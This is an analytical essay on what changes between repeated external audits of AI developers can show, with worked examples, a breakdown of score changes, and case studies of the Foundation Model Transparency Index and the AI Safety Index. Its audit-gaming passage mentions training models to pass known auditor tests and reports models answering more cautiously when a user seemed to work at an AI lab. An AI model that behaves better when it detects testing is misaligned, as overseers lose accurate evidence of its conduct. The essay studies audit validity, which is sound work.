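# Repeated external audits as evidence of whether AI developers' safety practices are improving

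## What a change between two audits can mean

An external audit of an AI developer is an assessment by an outside body, which may work from public documents, tests of the company's products or its internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) lists a small group of private evaluators that do this work (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Researchers and non-profit groups also publish scorecards that grade developers side by side, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index.

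Accountants define auditing more narrowly than this. Brundage and colleagues want to reserve the term for rigorous checks with deep access to non-public information, and wrote in January 2026 that such auditing did not yet exist for the most advanced AI. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI components fit together, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and looked more like ordinary evaluations. A broader definition is more practical for studying trends because outsiders have repeated scorecards and product tests far more often than inspections of internal records.

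Auditors read published documents such as system cards (the reports companies issue with new models) and safety frameworks, which set out the risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Testers examine a model's behaviour by sending it requests and judging the answers. It is harder to examine internal practices, such as who can stop a release, how the company guards its unreleased models, and what it did after the last incident. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators get the same access as any customer.

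Repeated audits are becoming routine, and one US state is making them compulsory. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a statute that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied and explain each deviation, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report. California has created a register of AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have also agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the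 work.

People compare successive audit results because a single one is hard to interpret. Whether 55 out of 100 is good depends on how strict the scorers were and what they chose to ask. A rise from 40 to 55 can be interpreted without knowing these things, provided that nothing about the measurement changed between the audits.

A round is one complete run of a repeated audit. An indicator is one scored question within it, such as whether the company publishes its test results. The instrument is the whole measuring procedure, which consists of the indicators, scoring rules, scorers and sources of information. A baseline is the earlier result or the standard against which the auditor compares a later result. The standard may be the law, industry practice or the company's own policies, which the company can rewrite. A commitment is a developer's published promise about how it will act on safety.

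### Four meanings of "improving"

An improvement between two audits may mean that the developer disclosed more or kept more of its commitments. It may mean that its safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from causing harm, worked better. It may also mean that expected harm fell even though the models became more capable, because protections improved faster than the dangers grew.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside grading of developers' published policies, records that Anthropic committed to roughly annual third-party reviews but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A clean result from such a review is evidence that the company followed its own procedure, but the reviewer has not examined whether that procedure stops anyone from building a weapon.

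A hypothetical example shows how much the four can differ. A developer releases a stronger model between two audit rounds, and four auditors with perfect information would record the following.

| Meaning of "improving" | What the auditor counts | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| More disclosed | Documents published, of 50 sought | 20 | 35 |
| More promises kept | Commitments kept, of 10 | 9 | 7 |
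| Safeguards work better | Harmful requests blocked | 95% | 98% |
| Risk falls relative to capability | Dangerous answers per million harmful requests | 50 | 200 |

The last row depends on the row above it and on the model's capability. In round one, the safeguards miss 5 per cent of harmful requests, or 50,000 in a million. The model is weak enough that only one in a thousand of its answers to those requests would help someone do serious damage, which makes 50 dangerous answers. In round two, the safeguards miss only 20,000 requests, but the new model is more capable and one in a hundred of its answers to them is dangerous, which makes 200.

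So the auditor who reads documents and the one who tests refusals both report progress, while the one who checks promises reports decline. All three are correct, but none has measured the danger per attempt, which has quadrupled. Real auditors would struggle to measure it because they would have to estimate how much a given answer helps the person who asked. Even for simpler properties, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

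### Six reasons for a changed score

Suppose that an auditor scores several companies out of 100 and publishes the average, S₁ in round one and S₂ in round two. The change is a sum:

S₂ − S₁ = P + I + C + A + G + N

P is the part of the score change that comes from real change in practice. I is the part that comes from a changed instrument, C from a changed set of companies, A from changed access to information, G from audit-gaming, and N from scoring noise. Each is measured in points and can be positive or negative.

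Most readers assume the whole change is P. Even when they are right, P covers only the practices that the indicators measure. On a scorecard about transparency, for example, P is a change in disclosure. A positive P also doesn't show that the audit caused the improvement, since companies might have improved anyway. Judging that requires a comparison group of similar companies that nobody audited.

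The instrument term I arises when the auditor asks new questions, drops old ones, scores more strictly or brings in different scorers. (Sources of information are also part of the instrument, but access has its own term here because the company largely controls it.) In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing attack success rates, which measure how often attempts to make a model misbehave succeed. It must make sense to compare the underlying quantities, and each rate must validly measure its quantity. Their analogy is a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old, which would be invalid at any sample size.

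Something similar happens in AI testing when one team counts a single attempt per request and another counts the best of many. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, a tester who tries once per request reports a success rate of 5 per cent, while one who tries twenty times reports 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, for the same model. An auditor can guard against such jumps by keeping some indicators identical across rounds (anchor indicators) or by having scorers apply both the old and the new instrument in one round (a bridge round).

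C is the change in the average score caused by a change in which companies are audited. For example, three companies score 60, 50 and 40, an average of 50. If a fourth company joins the next round and scores 10 while the others' scores stay the same, the average drops to 40 although no company has become worse. C is zero if the reader follows one company or a fixed cohort, meaning the companies that the auditor assessed in every round under comparison.

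A change in the auditor's access can raise or lower a score even if the company's practices stay the same. Many scorecards give no credit for what the auditor cannot see, so a company that answers a questionnaire for the first time may gain ten points for things it has done for years. Deeper access may also reveal faults that were there all along, which lowers the score even though the auditor now knows more. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Access is therefore unlikely to be random, since a company has more reason to grant it when it expects a favorable assessment.

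Audit-gaming means raising an audit result without a matching improvement in the practice the audit is meant to measure. A crude version is to train a model to refuse the exact requests the auditor used last time. The usual defence is a held-out test, which the company has not seen and so cannot prepare for item by item. Brundage and colleagues connect the problem to Goodhart's law, the idea that once a metric becomes a target, people optimise it and neglect what it stood for.

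The border between G and P depends on which kind of improvement the reader has in mind. A company that writes a policy document purely to gain a point has still disclosed more, and it has gamed the audit only if the point was supposed to indicate safer conduct. A score can also be too favourable without anyone having planned it. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but the models' answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. If a model reacts this way to a tester it recognises, its behaviour will look better in tests than in ordinary use, and a change in how well models recognise testers will look like a trend in safety.

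The remaining term is noise, N. Two scorers can disagree about the same vague paragraph, and a model can answer the same request differently on different days. In a paper on American school rankings, Kane and Staiger (2002) trace the volatility of test scores to small samples (the average elementary school had sixty-eight pupils per grade) and to one-off events that a larger sample would not fix, such as a dog barking in the playground on the day of the test. An AI audit with a few dozen indicators and two or three scorers is open to both problems. The change between rounds is also noisier than either score, because it contains the errors of both. If each score has a standard error of 4 points and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of √(4² + 4²), about 5.7. Repeating the tests and adding scorers will shrink N but not the other terms, which is why Chouldechova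 and colleagues worry more about systematic mismeasurement than about sampling variation.

Suppose the average score rises by 8 points. Practice may have improved by 8 while everything else stayed the same. Practice may instead have stayed the same while easier questions added 5 and fuller answers to the questionnaire added 3, or it may have become worse by 4 while gaming added 12. The two published scores are identical in all three cases. They give one equation with six unknowns. A third round does not help by itself, since it adds one more equation and six more unknowns. Isolating the change in practice, P, requires either holding the other terms at zero or measuring them separately, and both take information that the scores do not contain.

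The terms in the sum also can't always be separated cleanly. If a company improves its security in the same year that the auditor doubles the weight on security, part of the score increase exists only because both changes happened, and the analyst can count it under P or under I. The equation still balances if the analyst treats the changes as happening one at a time in a stated order, but a different order will give somewhat different terms.

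### Why the worst score tends to rise

Noise is usually as likely to lower a score as to raise it. That stops being true when someone selects companies by their scores, as journalists and regulators do when they single out the worst performer and check a year later whether it has reformed.

Imagine eight companies whose practices never change. Four deserve a score of 40 and four deserve 60. In each audit, luck adds or subtracts 10 points from each company's score with equal probability. In a typical first audit, two of the companies that deserve 40 score 30 and the other two score 50, while two of the companies that deserve 60 score 50 and the other two score 70. The average is 50.

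The press names the two companies that scored 30. Both deserve 40 but had bad luck. In the next round each has an even chance of scoring 30 or 50, so their expected score is 40, which is 10 points higher without any reform. The two leaders, at 70, can expect to fall to 60, and commentators may well call them complacent. The expected average of all eight companies is still 50.

This is regression to the mean. In a simple case like this one, the expected second score is m + r × (first score − m), where m is the group's average and r is the correlation between scores in the two rounds. Here real differences and luck contribute equally to the spread of scores, so r is 0.5 and the expected second score is 50 + 0.5 × (30 − 50) = 40. Without luck, r would be 1 and the laggards' expected second score would still be 30.

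Regression to the mean has misled evaluators of a national programme, Chile's P-900, which sent resources to schools whose average test scores fell below a cutoff. Chay, McEwan and Urquiola (2003), in *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions that Use Test Scores*, showed that conventional estimates greatly overstated the programme's benefits, because many of the chosen schools had just had a bad year and would have recovered anyway. When they used the cutoff to correct for this, they still found a significant gain, but a much smaller one than people had believed. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* makes the same point about medical programmes, where regression is easy to mistake for success without an equivalent comparison group.

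*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* treats regression to the mean as something that occurs whenever two measures are imperfectly correlated, but *Scientific Misunderstanding* objects that saying a score changed "because of regression" does not explain why it changed. The objection is fair for a single company, because something particular happened to it, perhaps a scorer overlooking a web page, that the formula does not identify. The prediction also depends on which group the company is compared with. If the company with 30 is a newcomer, and newcomers average 35, the same correlation gives an expected second score of 32.5 instead of 40, so a jump to 40 would be more surprising and better evidence of reform.

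Regression to the mean is a poor explanation for a rise across a whole fixed cohort, because good and bad luck should roughly balance across developers. The exception is when the audits began because the entire industry had just had an unusually bad year.

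## The Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025: a trend measured with a changed instrument

The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades AI developers on how much they tell the public about their main model and about how they build, release and monitor it. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that people adapt to many tasks. Researchers from Stanford and other universities have published three editions of the index. The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025.

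*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) divided transparency into 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. One indicator, for example, is whether the developer discloses the size of its model. Of the original indicators, 32 covered the resources that go into a model, such as training data, human labour and computing power, 33 covered the model itself, and 35 covered its release and use. Two researchers score each indicator separately and settle disagreements by discussion. The company can then contest its scores before publication, as eight of the ten companies did in 2023.

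### Why the average rose in 2024

The second edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), kept all 100 indicators and the standard for awarding each point but changed how information was gathered. In 2023 the researchers searched the internet for what each company had published. In 2024 they asked 19 companies to report on every indicator, and 14 agreed. They then discussed the scores with each company over several weeks, during which a company could disclose more to gain a point.

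Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without those points, the 2024 average would have been about 44. Part of the remaining 7-point gain over 2023 comes from grading a different set of companies, since the eight graded in both editions rose by 19 points, compared with 21 for the overall average. The rest may be information that companies published between the two editions or that the first search missed.

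Much of this rise came from answers to a questionnaire, but it is still real progress because the index measures public disclosure and the answers went into public reports. The developer AI21 Labs also published its first model card (a standard description of a model) for Jurassic-2 during the process.

The index probably also caused much of the rise. The six companies graded for the first time averaged 57.5, only about a point less than the eight returning ones, so the request for a report seems to have had more effect than half a year of public attention. But all 14 companies had agreed to take part, so their scores are a poor guide to what other companies would have disclosed.

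The rise is much weaker evidence about safety practice. Three companies submitted the same model in both editions: AI21 Labs went from 25 to 75, Meta from 54 to 60 and OpenAI from 48 to 49. AI21 Labs had already trained Jurassic-2 when the first edition came out, so its 50 extra points can't reflect safer training. One of its new disclosures was that building the model had emitted 200 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. OpenAI's extra point came from its only new disclosure, that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, which implied that it could not detect text from GPT-4. Awarding that point is reasonable in an index of transparency, but anyone who took the score for a safety grade would have mistaken the admission of a missing safeguard for an improvement in safety.

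Companies also tended to disclose whatever was easiest. Twelve of the 14 described their model's risks, while only five evaluated unintentional harms and only four evaluated intentional ones. Each company chose which model to submit, and the team could not confirm that it was the most important one.

### What changed in 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score fell from 58 to 40 (truncated from 40.69). Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) called this "a significant decline from last year". The research team's longer announcement, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), drew the same conclusion but mentioned that the criteria had changed.

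As of early December 2026, the third edition was still the latest. Some citations date it to 2026 because a journal published Wan and colleagues' paper that year. Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices* describes progress in publicly documenting the impacts of foundation models as uneven across 13 organisations, but it uses a different method, so it can't extend the series.

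Only 9 of the 100 indicators in the third edition were unchanged from the second. The team derived another 36 from old ones by rewriting, splitting or merging them, and the other 55 were new. Some changes were meant to make the test harder. In 2024 a company could earn a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, even in terms as broad as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of development. New indicators covered such things as the total cost of the model, which only IBM and Writer (a company that sells AI to businesses) disclosed.

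Company participation also fell. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own website, 14 of the 19 companies the team contacted in 2024 (74 per cent) agreed to submit reports, compared with 7 of 23 (30 per cent) in 2025. The team wrote reports on six more companies itself, using public sources and an AI agent to help with the search. Those six averaged 25 points, against 54 for the seven that wrote their own.

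Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for this gap. A company that writes its own report can disclose things that outsiders could never find, such as how it organises its staff, and companies that decline to report may be more secretive in general. To separate the two, the team looked at six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as a change log or the terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. Companies that didn't report therefore scored about a quarter lower on these indicators but more than half lower on the whole index, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

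Finally, the set of companies changed. Five of the 14 from 2024 were no longer included, and four were added: DeepSeek (32 points), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14).

### The same nine companies in both years

The simplest correction is to use a fixed cohort, which here consists of nine companies.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Author of the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
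| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| **Average** | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** | |

The 2024 scores for Amazon, Anthropic and Google are calculated from their 2025 scores and the changes that Wan and colleagues report. The 2024 score for AI21 Labs is 75, its 2023 score of 25 plus its 50-point rise. The 2025 paper gives two different scores for Anthropic (46 and 43) and for Meta (31 and 28). The table uses 46 and 31 because the scores of all 13 companies average 40.69 only with those values.

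The returning companies' scores fell by about 6 points on average, while the published average fell by 17.2 before rounding. The other 11 points come from the change in which companies were scored. The five that left had averaged 62.6, and their departure accounts for 2.6 points of the fall. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, and their arrival accounts for 8.5 points.

All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but only seven did so in 2025. Limiting the comparison to those seven would also hold report authorship fixed.

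| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in each edition (14, then 13) | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote a report both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

The average decline almost disappears among the seven companies that kept reporting. This comparison may understate the industry's decline, since a company might stop reporting because it has become less willing to disclose. It excludes Mistral, which had the largest fall.

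Individual scores also moved a lot in both directions, which these averages don't show. The average fall for the remaining eight companies would be about 2 points without Mistral and about 11 without IBM, so the average depends too heavily on one company to describe the industry well. Wan and colleagues emphasise that companies went different ways. Meta and IBM were 4 points apart in 2024 and 64 points apart a year later.

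Comparing the same companies each year also changes the three-year trend. The six companies graded in every edition averaged 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025, so they were still 7 points above their 2023 average. Over the two years, AI21 Labs gained 41 points and Amazon 27, while Meta lost 23 and OpenAI 13. Wan and colleagues write that the 2025 scores reversed the progress of 2024 and returned to 2023 levels, which is roughly true of the published averages, 37 in 2023 and 40.69 in 2025.

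Even the seven-company comparison uses a different instrument in each year. A company that disclosed the same facts both times could have gained or lost points, and it is hard to say which was more likely. The stricter standards would push scores down, but the team also made some questions easier. It now asks about a developer's five largest data sources instead of all of them, and it often gives the point to a developer that lacks some information but names the supplier that has it. Companies also received example answers for the first time, and almost all of IBM's replies copied their format. The team replaced all but one of the indicators on a model's impact on society, and the average score for that part of the index rose from 15 to 29 per cent while the overall average fell.

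The team could have measured the effect of the new questions with a bridge round. The nine unchanged indicators might serve as anchors, but Wan and colleagues discuss how the answers changed without giving an average score. With only nine questions, a single changed answer would also move a company's score on them by 11 percentage points.

### How much of the change could be scoring noise

How often the two scorers disagreed gives a rough estimate of the noise. They disagreed on 206 of 1,400 judgements (14.7 per cent) in 2024 and 138 of 1,300 (10.6 per cent) in 2025.

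Suppose that each scorer, working independently, awards the point on a given indicator with probability p. The two then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The variance of one scorer's mark is p(1 − p), exactly half of that. This holds whether the scorers are slightly unsure about every indicator or completely unsure about a few. Over 100 indicators, the variance of a company's score is therefore

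100 × 0.106 ÷ 2 = 5.3 in 2025, and 100 × 0.147 ÷ 2 = 7.4 in 2024.

The two scores have variances of 5.3 and 7.4, so their standard errors are 2.3 and 2.7 points. The change between them has a standard error of √(5.3 + 7.4), or about 3.6 points. If scoring noise were the only source of change, about 95 per cent of changes would be within 7 points of zero.

The estimate assumes that errors on different indicators are unrelated and that all companies are equally hard to score. It also assumes that scorers who discuss a disagreement do no better than picking one of their two answers at random. This last assumption is probably too pessimistic, so the true scoring noise may be smaller.

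By this measure, the changes at Mistral, IBM, Meta, Writer, OpenAI and AI21 Labs are larger than scoring noise, and those at Google, Anthropic and Amazon are not. AI21 Labs is borderline, because checking nine companies at once makes it more likely that one will exceed the threshold by luck. A threshold that allows for this would be about 10 points, and AI21 Labs fell by 9. Scoring noise would move the nine-company average by no more than about 2.3 points in 95 per cent of cases, so its 6-point fall is too large to be scoring noise alone. The equivalent margin for the seven-company average is 2.6 points, so its 1.9-point fall could be scoring noise alone.

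Disagreement between scorers doesn't reveal every error, because both read the same report and will share any mistake in it. For the six non-reporting companies, the team compared its own searches with those of the AI agent. The agent found relevant information that people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, while people found information that the agent had missed on 8. Many of these finds would not have changed a score, but they suggest that the 2023 edition, which relied on human searching alone, missed a good deal.

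The companies' replies to their draft scores mattered even more. Wan and colleagues report that corrections and new disclosures at this stage raised scores by 9.71 points on average. That figure fits a total of 68 points over seven companies, probably the seven that had written their own reports. It can't be an average over all 13 companies, because 13 whole-number changes can't average 9.71. The 68 points would account for about 5 points of the published average over all 13. AI21 Labs gained 19 points by replying, twice as much as it lost between 2024 and 2025. Companies could also reply to their draft scores in the earlier editions, so the replies do not by themselves bias the trend. But if a company assigned fewer people to replying in one year than in another, its score could easily change by as much as most of the changes in the table.

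### Evidence that some companies really did disclose less

The best evidence for a decline comes from individual companies' disclosures rather than the averages. Wan and colleagues compared what companies disclosed on the same subjects in 2024 and 2025, and found several cases where a company had stopped disclosing information.

AI21 Labs was one of the highest scorers in both years, but it disclosed less about how it trained its model in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024 it reported that it had trained Jurassic-2 on 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text) using 6 × 10²³ computing operations, and it estimated the energy used and carbon emitted. In 2025 it gave none of these figures for its newer model, Jamba 1.6. It also described its hardware less precisely. It had listed 768 chips of one kind and 2,048 of another for Jurassic-2, but for Jamba 1.6 it reported about 1,500 processors, split roughly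 60:40.

OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. In the GPT-4 system card, it explained how it enforced its usage policies, with human reviewers, automated classifiers, warnings, suspensions and bans. The system card for o3, the model it submitted in 2025, had far less about enforcement. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 listed the kinds of harmful request the model should refuse, but Meta released neither a technical report nor such a list for Llama 4.

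Changes in the wording of questions cannot explain these omissions, since the information was public for the old model and missing for the new one. The omissions show that P, the real change in practice, was negative for some companies on some subjects. The overall change is less clear, because Wan and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate decline and did not count all the gains and losses on matching questions. A full count would have included many gains from IBM and Writer. Mistral's case also partly reflects a change of product. Anyone could download the weights (the numbers that make a model work) of its 2024 entry, Mistral 7B, but not those of its 2025 entry, Medium 3.

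The drop in participation is itself a decline. Of the nine returning companies, Mistral and Anthropic stopped writing their own reports, although Anthropic's staff still corresponded extensively with the index team. The companies that refused in 2025 gave various reasons, and one said its staff were too busy.

A company's total score is a bad guide to how much it discloses about safety. Ten of the 2025 indicators concern a model's risks and the measures built into the model to reduce them. OpenAI met seven of these with a total score of 35, while Writer met four with a total score of 72. OpenAI lost most of its points on other indicators, especially those covering training data and computing power, where it disclosed almost nothing.

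The index seems to have prompted new disclosures on one topic closer to safety, the protection of model weights from theft. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their weights, some for the first time because the index team had asked. An earlier study of companies' commitments to the White House had found that most signatories said nothing on the subject. A company earns the point by describing its security measures, and the index team does not test whether they work.

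## The AI Safety Index: expert grades over four editions

The AI Safety Index gives AI developers letter grades for their safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions, in December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Unlike the Foundation Model Transparency Index, this index relies on experts to judge how good a company's practices are. The institute hopes that publishing the grades will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

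The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Institute staff gather evidence from public documents, news reports, benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and a survey of the companies, and arrange it in sheets for the reviewers. The indicators for safety frameworks come from SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ratings.

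Each reviewer grades only the domains in their field. They give every company one letter grade per domain and decide how much each indicator should count. The institute converts the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, 0 for an F, with steps of 0.3 or 0.4 for plus and minus grades), averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores. Individual grades stay confidential.

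The table combines the July 2026 scores with those from the earlier July and December 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change since December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
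| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 (F) | – |

### How OpenAI lost its plus

Five companies' letters changed between December 2025 and July 2026. Meta's rose, and those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell.

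Every overall grade in the table fits the rule that a company receives the highest letter grade whose point value its score has reached. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28, and its grade dropped to a C because a C+ requires 2.3 points. Google DeepMind lost more than twice as much but kept its C by 0.01, and Alibaba Cloud lost 0.11 but kept its D−. The July 2026 report is inconsistent about OpenAI's grade, giving a C in the tables and a C+ in the text on overall rankings.

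If the institute instead awarded the letter nearest to each score, OpenAI would have a C+ in both editions and Z.ai a D in both. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek would still change letters. OpenAI's letters are also misleading over a longer period, because it received a C in both July 2025 and July 2026 although its score was 0.18 higher in 2026.

A single reviewer changing one grade could have raised OpenAI's overall score by roughly the amount it needed. The December edition required at least three reviewers per domain. With three, raising one reviewer's grade from C+ to B− adds 0.4 ÷ 3 ÷ 6, or about 0.02, to the overall score.

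Because individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't calculate how much the reviewers disagree. But they can work out how consistent reviewers would have to be for a given change to be distinguishable from random error. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain and each grade contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, about one step on the scale. An overall score averages 24 such grades, so its standard error is 0.3 ÷ √24, or 0.06, and the change between two rounds has a standard error of about 0.09. If random error were the only source of change, 95 per cent of changes would be within 0.17 points of zero.

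The changes at Meta, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek are larger than that margin. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin grows to 0.28, and only the changes at xAI and DeepSeek exceed it. OpenAI's change is far smaller than either margin. This calculation assumes the errors are independent, so it does not account for a reviewer becoming stricter about everything.

OpenAI's total also stayed steady, although its grades changed in five of the six domains. Its grade fell from B to C+ in risk assessment, from C+ to C in governance and from B to B− in information sharing. It rose from C− to C in current harms and from D to D+ in existential safety.

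### What the institute changed in July 2026

The Future of Life Institute argues that keeping its indicators "largely stable" lets it track how each company's practices evolve. This argument is much stronger for its index than for the 2025 transparency index, because all 35 indicators from December 2025 are among the 37 of July 2026. But the panel, the companies and the evidence changed.

The two new indicators, both in the current harms domain, cover serious incidents and how the company responded, and military use of AI. Suppose a company would earn a C on the seven old indicators and an F on both new ones. If a reviewer weighted all nine equally, the domain score would drop from 2.0 to 1.56 and the overall score by 0.07, more than twice OpenAI's drop.

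However, a count of letter-grade changes for the eight companies in both editions shows that the new indicators are a poor explanation for the falling grades.

| Domain | New indicators | Grades up | Unchanged | Grades down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Current harms | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Existential safety | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
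| Information sharing | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Grades for current harms rose more often than they fell, and most of the declines were in domains with no new indicators. Reviewers had also considered incidents before the index had an indicator for them. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of the December edition, Cumming (2025) attributed that round's lower scores for current harms largely to incidents involving ChatGPT.

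The panel shrank from eight reviewers to seven, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left, Robert Trager joined, and six stayed. If the two who left had graded half a point more generously than the six who stayed, Trager graded like the six, and everyone graded every domain, each company's score would fall by 2 × 0.5 ÷ 8, or 0.125 points, even if its practices stayed the same. The institute could check for this by publishing the averages across the six continuing reviewers for both rounds, which would not reveal anyone's individual grades.

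Adding Mistral could not directly change another company's score, though a very weak newcomer might make the others look better to a reviewer. It did lower the July industry average, which was 1.27 for all nine companies and 1.39 for the eight returning ones. Those eight had averaged 1.56 in December.

Finally, the companies that answered the survey changed between editions. In December 2025, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said companies were taking the index more seriously, and *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta was the only one of the five American companies not to respond. In July 2026, Meta responded and xAI did not.

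Not answering the survey can lower a company's grade in two ways. First, answering it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. With equal weights, going from an A to an F on that indicator would lower the overall grade by 0.07 points. Second, and probably with a larger effect, graders have less evidence, since the survey covers matters that companies rarely publish. These include whistleblowing, the subject of 16 survey questions and three of the four governance indicators.

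A completed survey has the opposite weakness. The institute says it cannot independently verify what companies tell it and "must assume official reports are truthful". A company that describes a policy it doesn't follow could therefore gain points, and the gain would look like a real improvement.

### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had moved from sixth place to fourth and xAI from fourth to seventh. These ranks exaggerate small differences, because only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth in December. Meta's new rank is not evidence that it improved, since it would have come fourth in July even with its old score of 1.10. xAI and Z.ai, the two companies that had been directly above it, both dropped below that score.

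Meta's higher score is better evidence of improvement. Its grades rose in four domains, and some of the rise may be because it answered the survey, where it shared details of its whistleblowing policy. But Meta also published a fuller safety framework and a long report on the risks of its Muse Spark model, with tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks. Reviewers credited it with more internal and external testing. This suggests that Meta disclosed more and probably tested more. Its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D−, so there is little evidence that its products became safer.

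xAI's loss of 0.52 points is too large to dismiss as a boundary effect. Its steepest declines were in information sharing (C to D) and governance (D to F), where the missing survey would matter most. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, but a company that stops answering questions leaves less evidence of everything. They also criticised xAI over the reported mass generation of child sexual abuse material, which could not lower its letter for current harms because that was already an F. The grades are good evidence that xAI became less open with its auditor, and weaker evidence that its internal practices deteriorated. To separate the two, the panel could grade xAI's December evidence again with the survey answers removed.

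### Larger changes in the earlier editions

The December 2025 edition changed more from the one before it than the next edition did. The Future of Life Institute kept 32 of the 34 indicators from July 2025. It dropped two that relied on one-off tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the technology company Cisco, because nobody could repeat those tests on newer models, and replaced them with a collection of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety. It also added three indicators on voluntary commitments. One of these measures whether a company endorsed the institute's statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, so two of the ten information-sharing indicators now measure cooperation with the institute.

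The panel grew from six reviewers in July to eight, and the index added Alibaba Cloud to the companies it covered. Anthropic and Google DeepMind completed the survey, and the institute listed this among the two companies' improvements. The institute also added an explanation of Chinese regulation to the evidence sheets, meant to make comparisons between Chinese and American companies fairer.

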